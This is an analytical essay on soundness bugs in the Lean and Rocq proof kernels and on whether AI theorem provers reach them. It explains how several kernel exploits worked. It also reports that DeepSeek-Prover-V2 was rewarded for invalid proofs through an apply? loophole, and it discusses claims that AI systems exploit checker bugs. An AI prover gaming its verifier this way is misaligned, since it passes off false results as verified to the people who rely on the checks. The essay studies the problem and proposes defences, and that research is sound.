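The nested-type bug became public through the AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody had proved or refuted it at the time.

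The proof passed the usual checks: it contained no `sorry`, Lean listed no axioms for it, and the kernel accepted it. Nanoda also accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to the kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference dates the corrected release to the same day and warns that even Comparator did not protect against the bug.

On August 2, Brossard (2026) sent a security mailing list *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, which demonstrated that Lean 4.31.0 would accept a proof of 0 = 1. Lean's replay tool, `leanchecker`, also accepted the proof, since it runs proofs through the same kernel again.

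Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. The argument was a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection specifies the structure its value should belong to. Here the value belonged to an unrelated structure, and the copy of nanoda that Kumar used did not compare the two. A single meaningless expression was therefore enough to get the proof past both checkers. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

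Brossard concludes that independent rechecking was not sufficient against this flaw. De Moura concludes that rechecking still works as long as users keep both kernels current, because the false proof needed two separate bugs. De Moura's view is more convincing for honest provers. If one honest proof in a million triggered each bug independently (an invented figure), one in a trillion would trigger both. Needing two bugs doesn't protect users in the same way against an attacker who knows about both, because the attacker can choose an input that triggers both.

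The case also shows that a second kernel can inherit bugs from the first. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types from the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation. De Moura expects that finishing the inductive types part of Carneiro's correctness proof for lean4lean would have exposed the bug.

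Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the affair: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura's reason was that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels, so the prediction is about deliberate exploitation. It is hard to imagine an honest attempt on the problem producing the Collatz file, with its matched hashes and carefully chosen projection.

### The cache for definitional equality

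The kernel has to test whether terms are definitionally equal so often that it stores the results. Until August 2026, it stored them by grouping terms. When it found that two terms were equal, it merged their groups, and it treated any two terms in the same group as equal.

Definitional equality is transitive in theory, so if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The kernel's test for it is incomplete, however. Any equality the test reports is correct, but it sometimes misses that two terms are equal, so it may accept A = B and B = C but not A = C.

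Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains an example with three recursive functions, each of which includes a proof that its recursion ends.

- **A and B** differ only in their termination proofs. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it finds A and B equal.
- **B and C** look different at first. After a few steps of computation they too differ only in their termination proofs, so the kernel finds them equal.
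- **A and C** contain termination proofs about different numbers, 1 and 0. These are proofs of different propositions, the rule doesn't apply, and the comparison fails.

With the old cache, the result for A and C could depend on what the kernel had compared before:

| Terms | Compared on their own | Compared after the kernel has found A = B and B = C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | equal | equal |
| B and C | equal | equal |
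| A and C | not equal | equal |

The "equal" in the bottom right corner is correct in theory, so it is harmless by itself. The danger was that the kernel could get both answers while processing a single declaration.

For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which is the type's induction principle, and rules for computing with it. For the natural numbers, the step of an induction takes a number and the hypothesis that the statement holds for that number. In the test file, an argument of one constructor counts as recursive, and so needs an induction hypothesis, only if A equals C. The kernel found them equal when it worked out the recursor's type but unequal when it worked out the computation rule. The type therefore required a function of four arguments, but the rule supplied only three, so the next argument took the place of the missing hypothesis, which made it possible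 to prove `False`.

Every proof in Mathlib went through this cache, but the affected kernels used the groups only for terms whose hashes matched. The test file's constants are chosen so that the hashes match at two points while the kernel builds the recursor's type, but not when it builds the rule. If hashes have 32 bits and behave like random numbers, the chance of two given matches both occurring is about one in 18 quintillion. A single chance match in a proof that wasn't designed to cause one would usually just help the kernel accept a true equality.

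The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows that fix #14806 reached users on August 21, three weeks before the September release that also lists it. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, so its result for A and C no longer depends on earlier comparisons. The comparison is still incomplete. Nanoda caught the exploits of this bug. There is generally no reason to expect the same mismatch from a checker that constructs the recursor in its own way.

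### The test for propositions

Because the kernel treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, it must not let a projection extract data from a proof. Suppose one proof of a proposition contained the Boolean `true` and another contained `false`. If a projection could extract the Boolean, the equality of the two proofs would give `true = false`, from which `False` follows. So before the kernel allows a projection that extracts data, it must check whether the type being projected from is a proposition.

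Lean's kernel got this wrong in two ways, one of which involved universe levels. Lean arranges types in numbered levels to prevent paradoxes such as a type that contains itself. Propositions are at level 0 and ordinary data types at level 1 or above, and a level can also be a formula. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* uses the formula `imax 1 0`, which simplifies to 0. The kernel compared the formula with 0 without simplifying it first, so it treated a proposition as data. Nanoda caught this bug (#14613).

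The other bug, #14807, involved terms that do not reduce. To classify a type, the kernel computed the type's own type and checked whether the result was `Prop`. When this computation stopped without a definite answer, the kernel should have rejected the term as ill-formed. Instead, it treated the type as a non-proposition and allowed the projection.

A computation can get stuck like this because the equality test is incomplete. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, one expression computes to `Prop` when given a proof of one proposition, but gets stuck when given a proof of another that the kernel considers equal to the first. Substituting one proof for the other changes how the kernel classifies the type. This doesn't involve the equality cache, but *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, also from Lean Kernel Arena, uses the old cache to make the kernel classify the same type as a proposition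 in one declaration and as data in another.

This reverses the pattern from the Collatz case. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately, accepted the bogus proof, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, the port, never had the bug. Separately written kernels can share a mistake, perhaps because programmers naturally treat "not shown to be a proposition" as "not a proposition".

People use structures and projections constantly, so Mathlib must have exercised this test a great many times, on types that reduced as they should. Source commands also rule out some of the borderline cases. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/proj-maybe-prop"* contains a structure that is a proposition at level 0 and data at every other level. Lean's `inductive` command rejects it, but the kernel accepts it. This case is sound because the extracted field is itself a proof whenever the structure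 is a proposition. It shows that the kernel accepts declarations that ordinary source cannot produce, and human-written libraries provide little evidence about how the kernel handles them.

### Very large numbers

Lean defines the natural numbers from zero and successor, so a million is by definition a million successors applied to zero. Computing that way would be far too slow, so the kernel stores specific numbers in binary and does arithmetic with built-in routines, which use the C library GMP for large numbers.

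Built-in arithmetic is safe only if it always agrees with the official definition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* pairs correct built-in arithmetic for specific numbers with a wrong computation rule for everything else, and derives `False` from the difference.

Lean 4 had a bug of this kind early on. In January 2021, Carneiro and Himmel (2021) discussed a proof of `False` that used the remainder of 1 divided by 0. Lean's library defines this remainder to be 1, but the built-in routine returned 0, and together these give 1 = 0. The proof fitted on one line of ordinary source code and listed no axioms, and Lean accepted it even at its strictest trust setting. Carneiro found the same mistake in the routine for large numbers.

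A prover could easily have run into this bug without trying to exploit one. Translators of informal mathematics often forget to exclude division by zero, which could have left a prover with a false goal such as "the remainder of 1 divided by 0 is 0". Computing both sides would have "proved" it. Human authors could have run into the bug just as easily, but Lean 4 was then so new that few had had the chance.

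GMP also has bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference, GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases included version 6.1.2 until August 2026. Lean now requires at least 6.3.0 (#14833). Independent kernels that do not use GMP would catch such errors. The notes do not mention any false theorem caused by these bugs.

Lean 4.33.1 also limits the size of each number the kernel will handle, to 128 MB by default (#14849). That is about a billion binary digits, or 320 million decimal ones, but the short expression 2^(2^30) exceeds it. The limit is meant to stop a compact proof from using up all the memory. It is also meant to address the concern about untested paths by keeping arithmetic in the range where, as the notes put it, the large-number code "is well exercised".

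A proof can use large numbers without a metaprogram, and an honest machine prover may well use them more than people do. In Aryal's comparison, OpenAI's proofs finished by evaluating numbers much more often than Mathlib's did. Most of those numbers are probably small, though nobody seems to have measured them. A prover that settles goals by brute calculation could use very large ones.

Fixed-size numbers have caused trouble outside the kernel. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported that Lean's compiler evaluated an expression for the largest 64-bit number as 1, while the kernel evaluated it correctly. Because the tactic `native_decide` relies on the compiler, four lines of ordinary source were enough to prove `False`. Henrik Böving fixed the compiler within five hours. A prover allowed to use `native_decide` could have hit this error without trying to exploit it,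 but Mathlib bans the tactic, so the result would not have entered the library.

### Counting references

Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. It stores the count in 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. In bug #14838, the count went past its limit and wrapped around. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and new data could overwrite it. Linux has had the same kind of problem. LWN, a Linux news site, describes how an overflowing count can free a page of memory that still has a vast number of references to it.

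In Lean, overflowing a reference counter could lead to a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The overflow probably occurs at 2^31 references, where a signed 32-bit counter would become negative. At the usual 8 bytes each, that many references take 17.2 GB, which is close to the 18 GB required.

Memory figures suggest that even enormous machine-written proofs are unlikely to trigger this bug, which requires 17.2 GB of references to a single object. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel needs 9.9 GB to check all of Mathlib. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times the size of Mathlib, so checking it would take around 50 GB if memory use grows in proportion. A third of that would have to be references to the same object, which is unlikely in an honest development. However, a program that deliberately copies one reference can reach the limit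 quickly.

The runtime now freezes a counter that reaches its limit, so the object stays in memory permanently. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, never had this bug. Lean4lean and con-leche are Lean programs, so they also depend on the runtime.

### Variables left behind in opaque values

When the kernel checks the body of a function such as `fun x => x + 1`, it replaces `x` with a temporary placeholder called a free variable. A finished declaration must not contain free variables, because they have no meaning outside the function. A proof with one left in it would still depend on an unproved assumption.

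The kernel checked that terms in definitions and theorems were closed, but it had no such check for opaque declarations, which are constants whose values the kernel checks once and never unfolds. Patrick Hulin's bug, #14484, exploited this gap. Ordinary source code cannot exploit it because the elaborator closes every term before sending it to the kernel, so human-written opaque declarations did not reveal the missing check.

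The attack has to run in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference notes that it does not work against Comparator. Lean's developers list two similar cases from August. Fix #14607 added more checks against free variables to address what they regard as only a possible soundness issue. Fix #14609 corrected a soundness bug in Lean's module system, which controls what each file in a project can access from the others. Neither problem affected Comparator users.

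### Rocq's termination checker and modules

Rocq's kernel handles recursive definitions directly, whereas Lean's elaborator translates them into recursors first. Here is addition in Rocq:

```
Fixpoint add (n m : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => m
  | S p => S (add p m)
  end.
```

The function adds `n` and `m` by removing one successor from `n` and calling itself on the smaller number `p`. Since `n` cannot shrink forever, the function stops. The guard checker in Rocq's kernel has to confirm that every recursive function stops. If it accepted a function with *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1, then *f*(0) would be a number equal to its own successor, which is a contradiction. One of the bugs found in Stérin's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 allowed such a number.

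The guard checker's job is harder than the example suggests. People want to write recursive functions on trees that contain lists of trees, or to pass the smaller argument through another function before the recursive call. Supporting each of these requires another rule for deciding that an argument has become smaller, and each added rule could be wrong.

Human-written proofs exercise the guard checker constantly, but mostly on functions that terminate. A person who writes a function that loops forever usually does so by mistake, gets an error message and corrects it. A machine searching for a function with some unusual property might try hundreds of recursive definitions and keep whichever one Rocq accepts. If no terminating function has the property, the search can succeed only through a guard-checker bug. This is the clearest way a search that isn't trying to exploit bugs could reach a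 kernel bug through ordinary source code, though there seem to be no reports of it happening.

The same prover would be safer in Lean in this respect, because even if Lean's elaborator is wrong about whether a function terminates, it must still produce a recursor term that the kernel accepts. This protection depends on the kernel generating recursors correctly, which it failed to do in the bug involving the equality cache.

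Rocq also has a module system quite different from Lean's. A user can describe an interface, which is a list of names with their types, and then write modules that satisfy it. A functor is a module that takes another module as input. The kernel must check that each module satisfies its interface and record any constraints on universe levels that follow. The constraints that Coq left out of its compiled files until 2014 came from such checks.

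Tassi found that bug in a human-written library, so strange input is not the only way to reveal kernel bugs. Ordinary human proofs are less likely to reveal Gilbert's more recent module bug, because triggering it requires turning off the safety check first, which an honest prover has little reason to do.

### Which routes an honest prover would take

The table sorts the bugs by how input could reach them. A hand-written export file can also reach the bugs labelled "Metaprogram", except for the free-variable, reserved-name and module-system bugs, which do not affect Comparator's check of exported files.

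| Route | Feature | What went wrong | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source | Remainder by zero (Lean, 2021) | The built-in routine disagreed with the definition | None reported |
| Ordinary source | Guard checker (Rocq) | It accepted definitions that never terminate | None reported |
| Ordinary source | Modules (Coq, until 2014) | Compiled files lacked some level constraints | `coqchk` caught it |
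| Sheer size | Large-number arithmetic, #14833 | Old versions of GMP had errors in corner cases | Kernels without GMP can catch it |
| Sheer size, in principle | Reference counts, #14838 | A 32-bit counter wrapped around | Kernels outside Lean's runtime are unaffected |
| Metaprogram | Nested types, #14576 | The kernel skipped unused parameters | Current nanoda catches it; lean4lean shared it |
| Metaprogram | Reserved names, #14616 | User names could clash with the kernel's own | Nanoda caught it |
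| Metaprogram | Universe levels, #14613 | The kernel did not simplify a level | Nanoda caught it |
| Metaprogram | Equality cache, #14806 | Results depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught it |
| Metaprogram | Proposition test, #14807 | A stuck computation counted as "no" | Nanoda shared it; lean4lean is believed not to |
| Metaprogram | Opaque values, #14484 | The kernel allowed free variables | Comparator is unaffected |
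| Metaprogram | Lean's module system, #14609 | A soundness issue in the module system | Nanoda caught it |

Every prover uses ordinary source, and most probably use little else. None of the eight confirmed Lean soundness bugs from the summer of 2026 could be reached from ordinary source, because all of them needed deliberately built input. The Lean project says that the last three Selsam reported matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for a development that only elaborates its own code. The GMP errors, which are not among the eight, are the only Lean faults from that summer in the table that an honest prover might plausibly reach by doing large calculations.

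An honest prover might also write metaprograms, such as a custom tactic to save work on a step that recurs in a long project, as human authors do. But such a tactic normally builds proofs of theorems, whereas the exploits for #14576, #14806 and #14807 all rely on an unusual inductive type. A custom tactic seldom needs to declare any inductive type, let alone one with an ill-typed parameter or a carefully chosen hash. If a programming mistake made it declare such a type, the most likely outcomes would be an error message or a wrongly accepted declaration that affects no theorem.

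Human proofs did not exercise the code containing the remaining bugs, as must be the case for the argument about machine proofs to hold. But a machine would also be unlikely to reach that code while imitating people or searching for proofs in ordinary source. The chance of triggering such a bug by accident therefore depends less on how odd a machine's theorems and tactics look than on whether the prover starts sending its own declarations to the kernel. A prover that is rewarded for every accepted proof and can put any code in its files has an incentive to do this that a human author lacks.

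## What provers do when asked only to prove theorems

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which nobody had asked to look for bugs, is the best-documented case of a prover that earned rewards for invalid proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in April 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two main stages of training. In the first, the model attempted problems it had not yet solved, and every attempt that Lean accepted was added to its training data. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted and 0 otherwise.

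On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems, but the small one solved 13 that the large one had missed. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used library facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. They presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

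The next day, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, Wang Jingting questioned the two sample proofs in the report's appendix. One of the problems concerns an *n*-by-*n* matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if the matrix contains an *a*-by-*b* block of ones, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof makes no real use of the matrix. It rewrites *ab* and *n* as cardinals, asserts the inequality between them, and leaves the proof of that inequality to a tactic called `apply?`.

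`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might help. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the author can carry on working. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) and the Lean users' thread explain what then went wrong in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used:

1. `apply?` found no lemma that settled the inequality and inserted its placeholder. Lean normally uses this kind of placeholder after reporting an error, and hides later messages to avoid clutter. Here it had reported nothing.
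2. Nothing in the proof fixed the universe level of the cardinals, so Lean raised an error and abandoned the theorem before sending it to the kernel.
3. Because of the placeholder, Lean hid that error too. The file compiled without complaint but contained no theorem.
4. DeepSeek's pipeline apparently looked only for warnings and errors. It found none and counted the problem as solved.

Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, confirmed in the thread that its checker relied on warning messages and expected the new version's checker did too.

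The kernel made no mistake, because it never received the theorem. Anyone who had tried to use the theorem in another proof would have found that it did not exist, but the reward was the same as for a proved theorem. When Jason Rute suggested that the model had found a soundness bug, Patrick Massot objected that the term refers only to the kernel, and Rute withdrew it.

At least three of DeepSeek's published proofs had this flaw, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, an easier benchmark of mostly school-level problems. The other 438 published miniF2F proofs passed a Lean user's check of their axioms. All three theorems are true, so the results gave no reason for suspicion. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, first thought the use of cardinals was a coincidence. He changed his mind after finding that they triggered the fault and that the model had introduced them for no apparent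 reason.

### The audit of August 2026

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, counted such proofs systematically. They ran the small DeepSeek model and two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, on four benchmarks. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. If the proof has a gap, the list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` uses.

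They used Lean 4.15.0, in which the theorem no longer vanishes. The kernel accepts it but records its dependence on `sorryAx`, which is correct behaviour. Searching the source text for `sorry` misses the problem because the proof contains only `apply?`.

The table gives the DeepSeek model's results on PutnamBench. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently of one another. In tree search, it first breaks a problem into steps, and the choice of which steps to pursue depends partly on the share of accepted proofs.

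| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions had a gap. With whole-proof sampling, four times as many attempts produced five more apparent solutions, four of them false, which is a small example of the selection effect from the earlier formula.

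Vamshi and Yang do not blame tree search for the higher counts. That seems right, because tree search also found more valid proofs, and the share of proofs with gaps was similar at 128 attempts. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The audit removed no proofs by the other two provers, and none by the DeepSeek model on the other three benchmarks. Training may explain the difference between the provers. In May 2025 one of Kimina's developers showed that Kimina's own checking server marked one of the appendix proofs as incomplete. A model trained with that server would have received no reward for the trick. The audit supports the claim that a prover may keep using a loophole that its own training rewarded, even on a later version of Lean. This is narrower than the conclusion of Ammanamanchi and colleagues that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification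 loophole that increases reward".

The audit could not have found a kernel bug, because a theorem proved through one would still show a normal list of axioms, and Vamshi and Yang did not use a second kernel. Even for gaps of the `apply?` kind, the clean results cover few proofs. Goedel-Prover's best PutnamBench run solved 36 problems, so by the three-over-*n* rule, finding no such gaps is consistent with a rate of up to about 8%.

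### How one accident becomes a habit

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took 256 problems at a time and had the model write 32 proofs of each. The method, called group relative policy optimisation, scores each proof against the others for the same problem. In its standard form, the score is the proof's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts *k* of the 32 proofs, each accepted proof scores

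√((32 − *k*) / *k*).

Each success scores 1 when half the proofs succeed, but √31, or about 5.6, when only one does. Training therefore reinforces a lone success most strongly, and a lone success is also the most likely to be a false acceptance.

A trick of this kind also transfers to other problems more easily than a real proof. A valid argument about orthogonal matrices is of little use on a problem about polynomials, but a placeholder can close almost any goal, so each new problem gives the prover another chance to earn a reward with the same trick.

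Rute was surprised that DeepSeek's model did not use `apply?` everywhere, and Leni Aniva guessed that training had not gone on long enough. The choice of problems may also have limited the trick's use. Ren and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to problems that the model could already solve, so it could usually be rewarded for a valid proof instead. But if they used the same faulty checker to select those problems, some may have been included only because the checker accepted invalid proofs.

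Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it by chance. With 256 problems and 32 proofs each, one round of training produces 8,192 attempts. If a model hits on some trick once in every 100,000 attempts, to use an invented figure, it will first do so after about 12 rounds on average. That is plausible for `apply?`, an ordinary tactic that people often use while writing proofs. If a model combines the ingredients of one of the summer 2026 kernel exploits only once in a billion attempts, the average wait is about 122,000 rounds. A reward of 0 or 1 also gives no credit for partial progress, so training can't lead a model towards such an exploit one ingredient at a time.

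That reasoning is weaker for a capable agent, which does not try things at random and may have read about a bug in its training data. Fixing a bug protects only people who install the fix, and developers of provers often stay on old versions because their benchmarks and tools depend on them. DeepSeek's version of Lean dated from the previous July, and Vamshi and Yang's was about a year and a half old. Anyone who trains a prover on a version of Lean from before August 2026 is using a kernel with several publicly documented soundness bugs. Using an outdated version is probably the most realistic way for ordinary training to reach the kernel's failure region.

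Ordinary training and testing also include goals that are impossible to prove, so any accepted proof of one is a false acceptance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks, many of them overlapping. They found 398 certified defects, including statements with counterexamples and statements whose assumptions contradict each other. Of these two kinds, only the statements with counterexamples are impossible to prove, because contradictory assumptions make a statement trivially provable.

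*A more robust RL pipeline*, by the pseudonymous GasStationManager (2025), objects that current practice rewards models for breaking the checker without notifying anyone. It proposes adding known false statements to the training set, so that an accepted proof of one would serve as an alarm. Rute replied that a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false, so the statements would have to be less obviously false.

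### Whether a prover has reached a kernel bug unprompted

There seems to be no published case of a prover getting a kernel to accept a false statement when asked only to prove theorems. As far as anyone has said, the Collatz file and the other finds of summer 2026 came from people who were looking for bugs or already knew of one.

The nearest cases involve other parts of the system. Rute recalled that Graph2Tac, an earlier Coq prover that Rute had worked on, found an axiom of `False` that the researchers had not thought to check for. A kernel is right to accept a proof from such an axiom, because the user decides which axioms to allow.

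GasStationManager also found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions used `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on Lean's compiler and that Mathlib bans. In one of them, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set, and nobody appears to have shown that any of the 11 is wrong. Still, the prover used a tactic that people contributing to Mathlib may not use, and this took no metaprogramming or hostile intent. A compiler fault like the one Irving reported in 2025 could have affected such proofs.

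In March 2026 de Moura said that AI companies' systems sometimes exploit implementation bugs. As Lean's creator he is well placed to hear of such cases, and the DeepSeek episode makes his statement plausible. But the companies, systems, bugs and number of cases are not public. An "implementation bug" could be a flaw in the kernel or in the surrounding software, like the `apply?` fault. It is also unclear whether the systems were doing ordinary proofs or had been told to attack the checker. The statement is decent evidence that provers exploit weak points somewhere in the pipeline, but little evidence of how often they exploit bugs in the kernel. The companies could settle that by publishing the cases.

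### OpenAI's October 2026 release

Unlike these cases, a very large volume of machine proofs involves no known kernel failure. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is one example. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code, is more useful evidence because it covers many subjects.

Aryal's random sample of 96 projects from the release contained about 36,000 theorems. If the other 428 projects are similar, there are nearly 200,000 in all, or about two thirds as many as in Mathlib. Having no known false acceptances among that many theorems would put the false-acceptance rate below about 1 in 65,000, provided that the theorems were independent tests and somebody would have noticed every failure.

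The second condition is doubtful. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on Xena to ask about AI-generated Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which puts the same questions to 26 Lean files, lists them as whether the code states what its authors claim, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Buzzard wrote that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet done the tests needed to answer all four, though he had no reason to expect failures. Only the last question can reveal a bug in Lean's own kernel, so for these papers "no known kernel failure" partly means that nobody has checked.

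Even the second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He compiled the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

At Artificial Wasteland, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The sample is tiny, but it fits the pattern in OpenAI's release, where the known problems also concern what the Lean code states.

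OpenAI has retracted three of its papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is only slight evidence that formalisation helped, because 55% of the papers had no Lean code. If Lean code made no difference, the chance that all three retracted papers would lack it is 0.55³, or about 17%, and the chance is higher if one error affected all three.

Some companies publish a stricter check along with their proofs. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists solutions by the company Axiom to problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Axiom's prover worked on problem B6 for 494 minutes and used 21 million tokens to produce a proof of 1,019 lines. The result of such a long search deserves extra checking. Axiom supplies a command that runs SafeVerify, a tool by GasStationManager that replays a proof and rejects nonstandard axioms. But the replay uses Lean's own kernel,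 so it would repeat any mistake the kernel made.

The machine record's one advantage over Mathlib's is that it comes from the kind of source in question. It shows that OpenAI's models are very unlikely to often produce obviously false theorems that Lean accepts. Otherwise it has the same weaknesses as the human record. Most of the theorems are presumably true, so invalid proofs could go unnoticed, and all of them come from a few models with shared habits. If each paper with Lean code counts as one independent test, there are about 325 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 65,000 to about 1 in 110.

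A prover's track record also goes out of date faster than a mathematician's. Mathematicians' habits change over years, but an AI company may replace its prover within months and train the next one on harder problems, so the old prover's record may not apply to the new one.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two people who work on formal methods publicly bet $256 on whether a bad Lean proof would fool experts for a time. Max, who also has a background in computer security, bet that one would. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, bet against it. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

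Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof, for example of an important result, and it passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the Lean users' forum.
- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that it is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a subtle bug in Lean.

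Both expect models to cheat and more soundness bugs to turn up. Max argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train on Lean, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by searching for them, or came across some when models cheated during training. If even one was found through cheating, it would be the first known example of a prover reaching a kernel bug without being asked to look for one.

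Thomas doubts that a flawed proof would survive two days of expert attention. Exploits tend to need conspicuous code, and a proof that passes Comparator has to exist as an exported file, which people can inspect without running any of the prover's code. Lean users can also test a suspicious declaration in several ways. For example, writing it back out as ordinary source exposes the malformed type in the Collatz file. Thomas worries most about volume, because a small flaw is much harder to find in a hundred million lines.

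Thomas's argument is stronger for short proofs that attract attention, as the Collatz file did. It took three days for Gopinathan to report the kernel bug behind that file, but reviewers could see much sooner that the proof was a cheat. 48 hours is not long for a development the size of the Fermat proof, so Max's argument looks stronger there.

The bet runs until September 2027, and nothing seems to have settled it by early December 2026. A mismatch like the one Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could count if it met the other conditions. A deliberate attack could count on the same terms, so Max could win even if no prover had reached a kernel bug by accident.

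## Evidence from compilers and automated solvers

No published experiment seems to have run proofs from ordinary provers and from human authors through the same faulty kernel. Researchers have done something similar with compilers, which translate source code into machine code, and with solvers that decide logical formulas. Both had been in heavy use for years before researchers tested them with large numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing.

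### Random programs and C compilers

The argument about machine proofs closely resembles an earlier one about compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that developers who leave a compiler's "comfort zone", for example by generating code automatically, can run into bugs quite often. Their evidence comes from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

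Csmith builds a program from the top down. At each point it picks a construct, such as a loop or an assignment, from a table of probabilities, and drops it if it would be unsafe there. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as following a null pointer, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. Csmith therefore analyses the code as it generates it and adds run-time checks, so that every program has exactly one correct result. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compile it with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority, that compiler is probably wrong.

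"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of its 79 bugs their highest priority. Simple code was enough to trigger some of the bugs. For example, the version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

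Even so, random programs seldom triggered these bugs. When Yang and colleagues compiled a million of them with a series of compiler versions, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about one in 18,500.

They had expected Csmith to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests missed, but it hardly did. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of lines executed from 75.13% to 75.58%, and the share of branches from 46.26% to 47.11%. Most of the bugs were presumably in code that the tests had already run, and needed an unusual combination of features or values. The coverage experiment suggested earlier, which would compare the branches of Lean's kernel that Mathlib and machine proofs reach, could miss bugs like these. It would be a warning sign if machine proofs reached new branches, but finding none would be only weak evidence that they are safe.

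One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. After about six processor-years of testing, Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimiser, where most of GCC's bugs were. It did find six in the unverified front end. Two more bugs made CompCert emit a number too large for its 16-bit field in a PowerPC instruction, because the formal description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, which runs next, caught those errors.

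### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about numbers, strings or other data and returns "sat" if some values make it true and "unsat" if none do. Verification tools give the solver a formula that describes an error in a program. If the solver returns "unsat", the tool treats the error as impossible. A wrong "unsat" is therefore much like a false acceptance by a proof checker. A wrong "sat" is easier to catch, since the user can ask for the values and test them. Researchers count both as soundness bugs.

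Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, tested two of the most popular solvers, Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5), with a tool called YinYang, which merges two formulas whose answers are known. For example, "*x* > 0 and *x* > 1" and "*y* < 0 and *y* < 1" both have solutions. YinYang introduces *z* = *x* + *y*, then replaces one *x* by *z* − *y* and one *y* by *z* − *x*. The merged formula must also have a solution, so a solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. In four months YinYang generated about 800 million formulas and found 29 soundness bugs. When the researchers joined the original formulas without mixing their variables, they could reproduce only 5 of 50 bugs.

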